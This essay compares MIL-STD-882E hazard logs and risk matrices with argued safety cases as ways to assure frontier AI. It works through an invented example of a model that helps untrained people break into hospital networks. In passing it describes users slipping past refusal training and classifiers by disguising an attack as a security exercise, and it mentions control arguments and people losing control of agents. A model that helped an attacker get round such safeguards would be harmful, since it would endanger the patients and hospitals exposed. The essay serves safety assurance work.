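# Task-based system safety and argued safety cases as models for assuring frontier AI

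## Two ways of showing that a system is safe

Assurance means giving people other than the builder justified confidence that a system is safe enough. An airline passenger cannot inspect flight software, and a ministry that buys a missile cannot redo the manufacturer's calculations, so the builder has to present what its engineers know in a form outsiders can check. Engineers have two established ways of doing this. In task-based system safety, the tradition of the American military standard MIL-STD-882, engineers carry out prescribed safety tasks, track known hazards and rate the risk of each, and a named official accepts the risk that remains. A safety case, the central document of the British Defence Standard 00-56, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

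Developers and governments now need a way to show that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is safe. Either task-based system safety or argued safety cases could provide one. The two traditions have more in common than a brief description suggests, and engineers developed both for machines that differ from AI models in several ways that make both harder to apply to AI.

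### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A lift in a block of flats illustrates the vocabulary. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a landing door that can open while the car is at another floor. The hazard exists even when nobody walks through the door. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. A fall down the shaft would probably kill, and its likelihood depends on how often the door opens wrongly and how many people pass it. The installer mitigates the risk by fitting an interlock, which holds the landing door shut unless the car is behind it. Interlocks wear out, and mechanics sometimes bypass them during repairs, so some risk remains. Someone, presumably the building's owner, has to accept this residual risk before the tenants move in.

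The owner is not a lift engineer and wants assurance. The installer might hand over a hazard log, which is the running record of known hazards. Its entry for the landing door has a risk rating before and after the interlock was fitted, a test certificate and a line for the owner's signature. Or the installer might write down a claim that tenants are adequately protected from falling through a landing door, and give reasons for it. The reasons might be that the interlock stops the door from opening, that these tests show it works, and that maintenance under the contract will catch wear before the lock fails. An inspector can then check each reason separately, for example by asking whether anyone tested the lock with the power off, or whether the maintenance contract survives a change of owner.

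The two military standards use these words in almost the same way. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), revision E of MIL-STD-882, defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with the probability that it will occur. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), Issue 8 of the British standard, defines it as the likelihood of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The standards differ on what counts as harm, since the American definition of a mishap includes lost equipment and damage to the environment, while the British standard covers only risk to life.

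Both standards are mainly concerned with harm that nobody intended. That is a sensible boundary for a lift and a questionable one for an AI model, since some of the worst outcomes people fear from AI involve a user who means to cause them. (The boundary is not watertight even in defence: British contractors have to consider deliberate electronic intrusion as a possible cause of an accident.)

### The standards and their dates

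The US Department of Defense writes MIL-STD-882 into contracts for weapons, vehicles and other systems. An early revision, *MIL-STD-882A* (Department of Defense, 1977), gave the main objective as designing safety into systems. Revision D, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2000), moved the descriptions of individual tasks out of the standard as part of a reform of defence purchasing, and left a short set of general requirements. Government and industry users asked for the tasks back, and revision E restored them in May 2012 under four headings: management, analysis, evaluation and verification. The department amended revision E in September 2023. A year later, a department briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), reported that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in revision E, and that a revision F would follow if the department approved one.

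Defence Standard 00-56 (now numbered 00-056) does a similar job in British contracts. The main change in Issue 8, published on 14 October 2023, was to replace every "should" with "shall". The Ministry of Defence requires the contractor to produce a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The contractor chooses the methods and tools but must justify that choice in the safety case. The standard draws on a British legal principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and must reduce intolerable risks whatever the cost.

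### Whether the work was done, and whether the claim holds

The main difference is what the decision-maker has to decide at the end. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official looks at the hazards the programme has identified, checks that the contractor did the required work on them, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation. Whether a risk is acceptable therefore depends on an official's decision, and the mandatory requirements do not include an overall argument that the system is safe. The reader of a British safety case has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim that the system is safe. A contractor could carry out every planned activity and still fail to support that claim, because the tests covered the wrong conditions or because a step in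 the reasoning does not follow.

The American standard requires more senior officials to accept greater risks. According to *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the standard's definitions (Rodriguez, 2012), the program manager accepts risks rated Medium or Low, a program executive office accepts Serious ones, and a still more senior acquisition executive accepts High ones. A representative of the users must also formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

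Rodriguez also explained why revision E dropped the term "residual mishap risk". The older concept required someone to accept the risk at only one point, but since March 2007 the department's policy had required acceptance before any exposure of people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. The older concept had also encouraged programmes to "close" hazards and stop looking for further reductions. Residual risk remains a useful general term, and British contractors still have to determine it, but the American experience suggests that programmes can stop looking for improvements too early once someone has signed for a risk.

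The two approaches also differ in what the contractor must prove. An American contractor has to show that it did the work in the contract, recorded the hazards and verified the mitigations. It does not have to prove that the system as a whole is safe; a government official takes responsibility for concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the British standard, the contractor must demonstrate that its arguments and evidence are "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy". The Ministry of Defence also requires engineering work capable of finding evidence that could refute a safety claim. The supporting evidence must be diverse, so that an error in one test does not invalidate the whole argument. Even then, only an accountable person nominated by the ministry, not the contractor, can judge the risk tolerable, with the safety case to support that judgement.

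How heavy this burden is in practice depends on what happens when the argument falls short. A contractor with gaps in its evidence may offer a rationale for operating the system anyway and ways to mitigate the residual risk. The ministry's online guidance for project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), allows a project to pass a milestone with "caveats" on its safety case, but warns teams against rushing that decision under schedule pressure.

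The standard also does not guarantee external challenge, meaning scrutiny by people outside the developer who can see the evidence and dispute the conclusion. The ministry may appoint an independent safety auditor, and the contractor must then give the auditor reasonable access to its safety information, but the standard allows projects without one. If nobody can challenge a safety argument, it gives an outsider little more assurance than a well-kept log would.

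### What the word "checklist" gets wrong

Task-based system safety has no fixed list that every American programme must complete, so the critics' word "checklist" fits it badly. A contract may specify tasks, but if it names none, only the standard's definitions and general requirements apply. Between 2000 and 2012 the standard contained no task descriptions. Meeting even the general requirements takes judgement, starting with a systematic analysis to find the hazards. American programmes write safety assessments as well as logs. Revision E of the standard includes a Safety Assessment Report among its evaluation tasks, and revision D had already listed such a report among the items a programme might order.

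British safety cases contain much of the machinery that people associate with American practice. The Ministry of Defence makes contractors keep a hazard log and estimate the severity and likelihood of accidents, using a risk matrix (a table that turns the two into a rating) where its policy calls for one. Bidders must submit a compliance matrix showing which clauses of the standard they will and will not meet. ASEMS describes a risk assessment as the core of the safety case. A case should show at least nine things, several of which concern process. It should show, for example, that the safety management system ran as defined and that staff in key roles were competent. A safety case can therefore turn into paper compliance, as the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft found, with documents that meet the requirements while the hazard they describe stays uncontrolled.

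The main remaining difference between the two approaches is the role of the hazard log. In the American process, the decision rests on the log, with its ratings and acceptances. In a safety case, the log is one piece of evidence among others, and the contractor has to defend its completeness. This matters because closing every entry in a log gives no protection against a hazard that nobody entered. American analysts also look for missing hazards, but in a safety case the contractor explicitly claims to have found the hazards that matter, and a critic can dispute that claim without first naming a missing hazard.

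In AI policy, the closest counterpart to the task-based approach is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (the NIST AI RMF). It resembles the task-based approach in form, setting out activities for identifying, measuring and managing risks without requiring an overall argument that a system is safe. However, it is not derived from MIL-STD-882, and it lacks the military standard's contractual force and hierarchy of officials who must sign off, so evidence about how that standard has worked applies to it only loosely.

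### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Both traditions need someone to specify what the system is for. A safety case covers a given application in a given environment, and the Department of Defense defines a system by its designated function within a stated environment. A lift only goes up and down, but a frontier model may write software for one user and answer chemistry questions for the next, and its developer cannot list in advance all the settings in which it will be used. Existing AI standards offer limited help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them predate frontier AI and address narrow systems.

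The technology also changes quickly, which Ziosi and colleagues link to a lack of stable scientific consensus. They warn that the safety practices now emerging for frontier AI may fit poorly with established risk management, or even undermine it. They sort the open problems into missing scientific or technical consensus, conflict with established frameworks, and poor implementation of what experts already agree on.

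That sorting is relevant to the choice between the two traditions, though Ziosi and colleagues do not use it that way. Prescribed tasks should help most with poor implementation, where people know what work is needed but fail to do it. Where the science is unsettled, nobody can yet write the right list of tasks. A safety case is still useful there because it states the doubtful assumption explicitly, although the assumption may still be false.

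The British standard already shows signs of this difficulty. The Ministry of Defence concedes in its notes that a contractor using machine learning may be unable to trace a safety requirement through to the software that implements it, and must then supply alternative arguments. Autonomous systems may also behave unexpectedly because of the way they work, so engineers have to establish whether unexpected behaviour is part of the design or evidence against the system's safety. This question rarely arises with a lift, because a door that opens on an empty shaft is a fault.

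There are no accident statistics for the worst harms from frontier AI. The Department of Defense generally prefers representative data on how often a mishap occurs, and it generally takes "Improbable" to mean a probability of less than one in a million. A lift installer can draw on long experience with similar machines. Nobody has a comparable record of models helping someone kill thousands with a biological weapon, or of people permanently losing control of AI agents, and collecting one would mean waiting for these disasters to happen.

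Under MIL-STD-882E, assessors who lack data choose among verbal descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible", and the choice then rests on judgement. A safety case also needs evidence, but it can use a different argument, such as an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. The difficulty then lies in the tests, which have to be good enough to show that the capability is absent.

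Defence procurement also involves a customer independent of the contractor. Under both standards, this is a government body that has access to safety records and can refuse the risk. When a company releases a frontier model to the public, it usually decides for itself that the remaining risk is acceptable, largely on behalf of people who had no say. If a developer copied the documents of either tradition without having an outside decision-maker, those documents would provide much less assurance.

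Which of the two traditions suits frontier AI better is partly an empirical question, and several very different kinds of evidence bear on it. Statistical reasoning shows that a period without failures supports only limited claims about a rare harm. Researchers have run experiments on risk matrices, on arguments and on the people who audit them. Accident inquiries have examined organisations whose paperwork was complete. Whole industries have built up safety records under different regimes, but they differ in so many other ways that a raw comparison proves little. AI developers have written their own safety documents, which raises the question of who could challenge those documents. The AI agent incidents of 2026 allow a first test of what each method would have caught.

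## How prescribed tasks, hazard logs and risk matrices work

MIL-STD-882E describes an eight-step process. A programme documents its approach, identifies hazards, assesses the risk of each one, identifies ways to mitigate it, reduces the risk, verifies the reduction, gets the right official to accept the remaining risk, and then monitors the system for the rest of its life. Engineers may return to earlier steps. Every programme whose contract cites the standard must follow these steps, but the numbered tasks are optional.

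The edition in force is revision E as amended on 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists it as the most current version, and the Department of the Air Force's May 2026 safety supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cites revision E. According to DeLuca and Vega's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024), the amendment added, among other things, a definition of civilian harm and a duty on programmes to identify requirements for reducing it.

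An invented example shows how the steps would work on an AI model. A company plans to release a general-purpose model that writes code and can run commands on a computer. Its staff worry that the model could help someone with no hacking skill break into a network. They ask 20 volunteers without security training to break into a practice network that resembles a small hospital's. None succeeds without the model, and six succeed once they can use it.

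### Setting up the log and finding hazards

In the first step, the program manager (the government official who runs the programme) and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, which safety requirements apply and how officials will formally accept risks. They also set up the hazard log, which both the contractor and the government can access. The Department of Defense requires every log to contain at least the hazard, the mishap it could lead to, the risk assessments, the mitigation measures considered, those selected, the hazard's status, the verification of any risk reduction, and the risk acceptances.

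If a contract includes Task 106, the hazard tracking task, each entry in the log also gives the system and subsystem, the hardware design or software release it applies to, the relevant requirements, the operating mode, the cause and the effects. The entry has three kinds of risk rating. The initial rating is a fixed baseline, the target rating is what the program manager plans to reach, and an event rating covers a particular occasion, such as a test, that exposes people to the hazard. The entry also identifies the person responsible for action and the method of verification. Each time an official accepts the risk, the entry records the official's title and organisation, the date and the location of the signed document. It also keeps a history of every change.

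The standard takes the officials who accept risks from defence policy. The AI company has no such officials, so it has to choose its own. It might let the head of the product accept Medium and Low risks, a vice-president accept Serious ones, and the chief executive accept High ones. It also needs a user representative equal in rank to whoever accepts the risk. In a military test, that representative is the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed. The people exposed to the company's model include patients in hospitals that never bought it, and nobody at the company represents them.

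In the second step, analysts work systematically through the hardware, the software, the points where people interact with the system, its intended use and its environment. They consult accident data and experience with similar systems, and consider the system's whole life. A contract can add specific analyses, such as a functional hazard analysis, which identifies the software functions that could cause or contribute to a hazard.

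The intrusion fits awkwardly into this step. The model writes code and runs commands as its designers intended, but for the wrong person, so nothing in it malfunctions. The standard also defines a hazard by an "unplanned" event and a mishap by "unintentional" harm, whereas the attacker plans the break-in and may well intend the damage. An analyst could reasonably reply that the company did not plan or intend it, but a stricter analyst could cite the text to justify leaving the hazard out of the log. The 2023 amendment does not settle the matter, because its definition of civilian harm concerns military operations during hostilities.

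If the analyst takes the broader reading, the entry describes the hazard as "the model gives an unskilled user effective help breaking into a network". The mishap is that an intruder disables a hospital's records and a patient dies. The causes include the model's knowledge of software flaws, its ability to run commands, and safeguards that a persistent user can get around.

### Rating the risk

The third step gives each hazard a severity category and a probability level. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, significant irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage or cost between $1 million and $10 million. It is Marginal if it could cause an injury that keeps someone off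 work for at least a day, moderate reversible environmental damage or a loss of between $100,000 and $1 million, and anything less severe is Negligible.

The hospital case is rated Catastrophic because a patient could die. This rating takes little guesswork, but Catastrophic is the highest category on the scale, so an accident that kills one person gets the same severity as one that kills a hundred thousand. This matters for AI because the worst outcomes people fear from it are far worse than a single death.

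Probability has six levels. The mandatory text describes them in words, and an optional appendix gives example numbers. The table shows the numbers from the 2012 text and the rating for each combination.

| Probability level | Example probability | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
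| Probable (B) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E) | less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F) | hazard no longer present | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

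Engineers write a combination as a short code, so a Catastrophic mishap with Remote probability is 1D, which the matrix rates as Serious.

To find the probability level for the intrusion, the analyst guesses that 200 unskilled people a year will seriously try to break into a real network with the model's help. She guesses that 1 in 20 of them will get in, and that 1 in 10 of those intrusions will cause a death or a loss of $10 million. Multiplying these numbers gives one catastrophic intrusion a year. None of the three numbers comes directly from the trial. Six of 20 volunteers succeeded, but nobody was defending the practice network, so she lowered the success rate from 30% to 5%, and the size of that reduction was also a guess.

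The analyst then has to choose a unit of exposure, and her choice can change the risk level even if her beliefs about the world stay the same. The appendix defines frequency as the number of mishaps during a specified exposure, and lets the programme measure exposure in missile firings, flight hours, years of service and so on. If the company counts years of service, one mishap a year is Frequent, and the risk is 1A, or High. If it counts conversations and the model has a billion of them a year, the same rate is a one-in-a-billion chance per conversation, which is Improbable. The risk is then 1E, or Medium, and the head of the product can accept it.

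The verbal descriptions give some protection against this trick. In their separate column for a whole fleet or inventory, a mishap that "will occur several times" is Occasional. One intrusion a year over a few years of service fits that description, which makes the risk 1C, or High. An honest analyst would probably reach High by either the yearly count or the fleet description. But a company that wanted a Medium rating could get one by choosing the unit that produced it, and a reader who saw only the code would not know it had done so.

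The military limits such choices somewhat. Programmes must document any numerical definitions of probability they use and get formal approval to depart from the standard tables. The Air Force (2014) let its programme offices add numbers to the probability levels if these agreed with the existing descriptions, but did not let them alter the severity categories. Nobody would enforce such rules on an AI company that adopted the method voluntarily.

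### Reducing the risk and checking the reduction

In the fourth step, engineers look for mitigations in a fixed order of preference. They first try to choose a design that removes the hazard. If that is not feasible, they change the design to make the mishap less severe or less likely. The third option is to add engineered features that interrupt the mishap, such as the interlock on a lift door, and the fourth is to add devices that warn people of danger. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on these alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards.

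This ordering carries over fairly well to AI. The company could eliminate the hazard by not building a model with these skills. It could change the design by removing the model's ability to run commands, although an attacker could still ask the model what to type. It could add a classifier, a second program that screens conversations and blocks those that look like an attack. It could alert its staff to suspicious accounts. Terms of use that forbid hacking would rank last, along with warning signs.

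Training the model to refuse harmful requests is harder to rank. It changes the product itself, which suggests the second rank, but a clever user can sometimes talk the model out of refusing, much as a hurried mechanic can ignore a procedure. The analyst has to choose a rank, and one near the top makes the safeguards look stronger without improving them.

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on applying a road-vehicle safety standard to military systems, notes that MIL-STD-882E gives little detail on specific mitigation strategies for different levels of risk. Programmes aim for the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", which is less demanding than the British ALARP principle.

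The fifth step is to select and carry out the mitigations and report each hazard's status at technical reviews. The company keeps the model's ability to run commands because customers want it, and adds refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring. It sets a target risk level of 1D, which is rated Serious.

In the sixth step, engineers check that each mitigation is in place and that it works. They may use analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, and they record the result in the log. The company confirms that the classifier runs in every version of its product. It then repeats the trial with 40 new volunteers, and none of them gets into the practice network.

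The analyst must now turn this result into a probability level. Suppose she judges that the safeguards prevent 99 in 100 of the catastrophic intrusions, which leaves one every hundred years. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 is still Probable, so the risk is still High. To reach the target of 1D, the safeguards would have to prevent more than 999 in 1,000. A trial with 40 people would almost certainly produce no successes at either level of protection, so the rating depends on the analyst's own estimate.

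### Accepting the risk and watching the system

In the seventh step, an official of the right rank accepts the remaining risk. The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), keeps the three ranks that applied in 2012. Program executive officers, the middle rank, accept Serious risks.

The middle rank is changing. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, reports that in November 2025 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a reorganisation of the program executive offices under new portfolio acquisition executives. The Air Force gave its program executive officers the new title from 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). Serious risks in the Air Force presumably now go to these executives.

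In the example, the analyst's 99-in-100 estimate means that the chief executive has to decide whether to accept the risk. If the analyst had rated the safeguards as more effective, a vice-president could have accepted it. The standard does not forbid the release in either case, because the matrix determines only who has to decide.

The eighth step lasts as long as the system is in use. The programme office keeps the log up to date and watches for changes in the hardware, software, users, missions and accident data. If it finds a new hazard, or learns that a known one is worse than it thought, an official must accept the new or revised risk. According to slides from a 2012 conference of NDIA, an American defence industry association, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment.

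This could be the most demanding rule in the process for an AI company. A newly trained model is clearly a new configuration, and so is a model that can now browse the web. It is less clear whether a change to the classifier or to the model's standing instructions counts, and companies may make such changes often. Attackers also learn new ways around safeguards while the model stays the same. Accident data may not reveal this, because a hospital often cannot know after a break-in that the intruder used a particular model.

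### Software without a failure probability

The standard uses a separate method for software, because the Department of Defense accepts that the probability that a single software function will fail is difficult to determine and cannot be estimated from historical data. The method replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. An analyst first assigns the software a control category from 1 to 5.

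Autonomous software (category 1) controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing else can intervene to prevent a mishap. Semi-autonomous software (category 2) leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act, or shows an operator information that requires an immediate response. Redundant fault tolerant software (category 3) issues commands that someone or something else must complete, and the system has several independent protections. Influential software (category 4) provides safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions, but no one has to act on it to avoid a mishap. Category 5 software has no effect on safety.

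The control category and the severity together give a software criticality index, as in this table.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the software needs, and does not rate risk. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they also skip the design analysis. Software at index 4 needs only safety-specific testing, and software at index 5 needs nothing further.

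If the company's model only answered questions, the analyst might call it Influential, which gives index 3 for a Catastrophic hazard. The version that runs commands by itself looks Autonomous, which gives index 1. In a missile system, requiring a human to approve each command adds protection and might help to justify category 3, but here the user who would approve the commands is the attacker. The categories assume that the operator wants to avoid the mishap. They also refer to control over hardware that is part of the system, whereas the hospital's computers belong to somebody else. The analyst can adapt the categories, but she would then be using her own criteria instead of the standard's.

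A large AI model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numerical values that it acquires in training, rather than from the conventional code that runs it. Engineers can inspect those values, but they cannot yet read them like a program to rule out dangerous behaviour. A company could therefore analyse its conventional code, declare the Index 1 task complete and learn little about the hazard.

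Under the standard, a programme that has not carried out the required work at index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal assessment for the proper official to accept the High risk. The rating for missing work is Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 and Low at index 4. Missing evidence therefore counts against the system, but the rule has no effect if someone marks an inadequate analysis as complete.

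An optional appendix offers a way to rate the work's findings by counting safeguards. A software defect is a High risk if it can lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, or if no independent interlock remains to prevent one. The risk is Serious if one independent interlock or human action remains, and Medium if two remain. It can be Low if three remain and the software only influences the mishap.

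The company might claim a Low risk because it has three safeguards, but they may not be independent. A user who disguises an attack as a security exercise may get past both the refusal training and the classifier with the same words, and account monitoring may miss him too if it relies on the classifier's alerts. Counting safeguards avoids inventing a probability, but it requires an equally important judgement about whether they are independent.

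### The voluntary framework for civilian AI

The NIST AI RMF groups its activities under four functions. The govern function covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, and the map function covers the setting in which it uses AI and the risks that arise there. The organisation assesses those risks under the measure function and acts on them under the manage function. NIST has also published a profile that adapts the framework to generative AI.

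Banks and insurers now have a more detailed version, the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which has 230 controls. A partnership led by the US Treasury, with executives from more than 100 financial institutions, announced it in February 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Taft on Mondaq, the framework comes with a questionnaire about how far a firm has adopted AI, a matrix of risks and controls, a user guidebook, and a reference guide with examples of "effective evidence" for each control.

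The controls describe things an organisation does. The examples here come from the financial version, which divides NIST's framework more finely. Govern 1.2.3 reads "The organization develops an AI Acceptable Use Policy." Under Measure 2.10.1, the organisation carries out an initial examination of privacy risks, documents the results, and sets up mechanisms to manage incidents such as data breaches. Under Map 5.2.2, it consults stakeholders and develops action plans to detect, prevent and mitigate potential harms.

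The AI company could do all of this about network intrusion and still avoid the decision that MIL-STD-882E would require. It could consult hospitals, produce an action plan and write an acceptable use policy, which the military standard would put in its lowest rank of mitigations. None of the ten controls in Taft's sample sets how severe or likely an intrusion must be before a more senior person has to decide, or specifies who must accept the risk. (Ten out of 230 is a small sample, and Taft picked controls of interest to lawyers.) NIST leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk.

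The NIST framework has the advantage of being written for AI, and its financial version covers privacy and outside suppliers, which the military tables barely mention. A developer could also combine the two approaches, using the civilian functions to organise its work and a military-style log to record each hazard and its acceptance. This would not settle who outside the company could refuse the risk.

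### The case for prescribed tasks

The best argument for the task-based model is that it makes omissions visible. An inspector does not need to understand how a neural network works to see from the log that a hazard has no verification method, that nobody has signed for it, or that the signature is dated after the release. Judging whether a long technical argument supports its conclusion takes much more expertise, and governments may find few people with that expertise who do not already work for an AI developer.

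Skipped work is also hard to hide under this process. A company can write a persuasive essay about its model's safety without mentioning the tests it left out. Under the software rules, missing work at index 1 becomes a High risk that a senior official has to accept by name. Similarly, no amount of training or warning can move a hazard to Eliminated in the probability table. Anyone getting round these rules has to record something false or find a convenient interpretation, and the log preserves a record for later investigators.

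Because every hazard goes through the same steps, a government could compare one version of a model with the next, or one company with another. If the intrusion hazard moved from 1C to 1D between two releases, a reviewer could ask what had changed. The comparison would work only if everybody used the same definitions, but a regulator could set several of them in advance. It could add severity categories above a single death, specify which outside official accepts High risks, and require companies to count mishaps per year of service.

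Putting even invented numbers in the log has some use, because other people can then correct them without rejecting the analyst's whole assessment. A hospital security chief might know that far more than 200 amateurs a year try to break into networks, and a police force might know how often such intrusions do serious damage. A regulator could not correct the most important estimate this way, because nobody has yet observed how well the new safeguards hold up against determined attackers.

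## How an argued safety case works

A safety case developer starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and works back to what else would have to be true, whereas a hazard log starts with the hazards that engineers have found. Under the Ministry of Defence's definition, the conclusion holds only for a stated use in a stated setting. The ministry distinguishes the case from the safety case report, a summary that the project produces at milestones such as user trials. Officials sign the report, which describes the evidence at one moment, but according to ASEMS they cannot approve the underlying body of evidence.

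### The parts of a case and two ways to draw them

The lift installer's case has the usual parts. Its top claim is that tenants have adequate protection from falling through a landing door. The context is the conditions under which the installer makes this claim, such as the building, its users and the maintenance contract. The installer divides the top claim into sub-claims, such as those about the interlock and maintenance, and keeps dividing until each is narrow enough for a test result or document to support it. Those results and documents are the evidence.

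The remaining part is the reasoning that connects the others, which a hazard log does not record. A certificate might show that an interlock worked 10,000 times on a test bench. The installer still has to explain why this is good evidence that it will work in a dusty shaft nine years later, and why the sub-claims, if all true, would be enough for safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the starting assumption that a system is unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

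Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed, the claims are "goals" and the items of evidence are "solutions". The author can place a "strategy" between a goal and its sub-goals to explain how the goal is divided. Three more kinds of box hold the context, the assumptions and the justifications. One type of arrow shows what supports what, and another connects these three kinds of box to the goal they apply to. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

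A safety case in the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) form has only those three elements. An "argument" here is one link between a claim and whatever supports it, and most links are one of two kinds. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as when the installer deals separately with each way the door could open on an empty shaft. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing, such as the same interlock on a test bench. Each link can carry a side-claim that the step is legitimate, for example that the list of ways is complete or that the bench resembles the shaft. Reviewers should probably spend most of their time on the side-claims, because an author can hide a large assumption in a short one.

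The Ministry of Defence ranks arguments by strength. The strongest are deductive arguments, whose conclusions are already contained in the evidence. Inductive arguments, which extrapolate beyond the evidence, come second, and arguments that depend on expert judgement or custom come last. Evidence about the product generally counts for more than evidence that the developer followed a good process. A safety case for a frontier AI model would rely almost entirely on the two weaker kinds of argument, since nobody can deduce from a set of test results how a model will respond to every possible user.

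### An inability argument for the network intrusion

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four types. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. In a control argument, the model might be capable of causing one, but the developer claims that safeguards would prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would behave well even if it could do otherwise. In a deference argument, the developer relies on other AI systems that have judged the model safe.

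The AI company with the network-intrusion hazard cannot make an inability argument for its main model, because its trial with volunteers showed that the model helps untrained people break in. It would have to argue from control instead. Suppose the company also wants to release a smaller, cheaper model without paying to run the classifier. It would need to show that this model is too weak to give untrained people meaningful help with breaking in.

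Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, provide a pattern for this. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. The top claim in their pattern is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. They leave "unacceptable" without a number, on the grounds that nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical risk threshold. (Buhl and colleagues did put a number in their own illustrative sketch, where a risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more.)

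The company first splits cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which AI might make possible and nobody has seen yet. It can list and test the conventional attacks, but it can only promise to watch for novel ones, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline in an emergency.

Each entry on that list is a risk model, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The company picks a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who looks for software flaws in a hospital's network and exploits them. Goemans and colleagues arrange attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced state. They define uplift as raising an attacker to a higher tier, which for the data analyst means reaching the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three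 years of professional experience. The developer should test at least the easiest risk models, those that demand the least skill from the AI model, because an AI model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to enable difficult ones.

The company can't let strangers attack real hospitals, so it uses proxy tasks that it can test safely and that should predict success in a real attack. These are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Forty challenges cover finding flaws and another 40 cover exploiting them. To interpret the scores, the company first gives the challenges to data analysts and to apprentices who have only an internet search engine. It then tests the model alone, the model with an engineer who gives it hints, and a new group of analysts who can consult the model. The table gives the fictional average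 scores.

| | Finding flaws (of 40) | Exploiting flaws (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with internet search | 5 | 3 |
| Apprentices with internet search | 18 | 14 |
| Company's threshold | 12 | 9 |
| Model alone | 6 | 4 |
| Model with an engineer's hints | 9 | 6 |
| Non-experts with the model | 8 | 5 |

The company set its thresholds about a third below the apprentices' scores, as a safety margin in case the tests understate what the model can do. Every result falls below the thresholds, so the company concludes that the model cannot raise a data analyst to the level of an apprentice.

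Goemans and colleagues recommend "sufficiently conservative" thresholds but give no rule for how conservative they should be. A company that wanted to pass could choose a thin margin, much as the analyst with a risk matrix could choose a convenient unit of exposure. Unlike the risk matrix, though, the safety case has to justify its threshold, and a reviewer who rejects the justification can say which part of the conclusion fails.

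### Attacking the argument

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Authors should look for defeaters themselves and record their answers, but outsiders are likely to find better defeaters.

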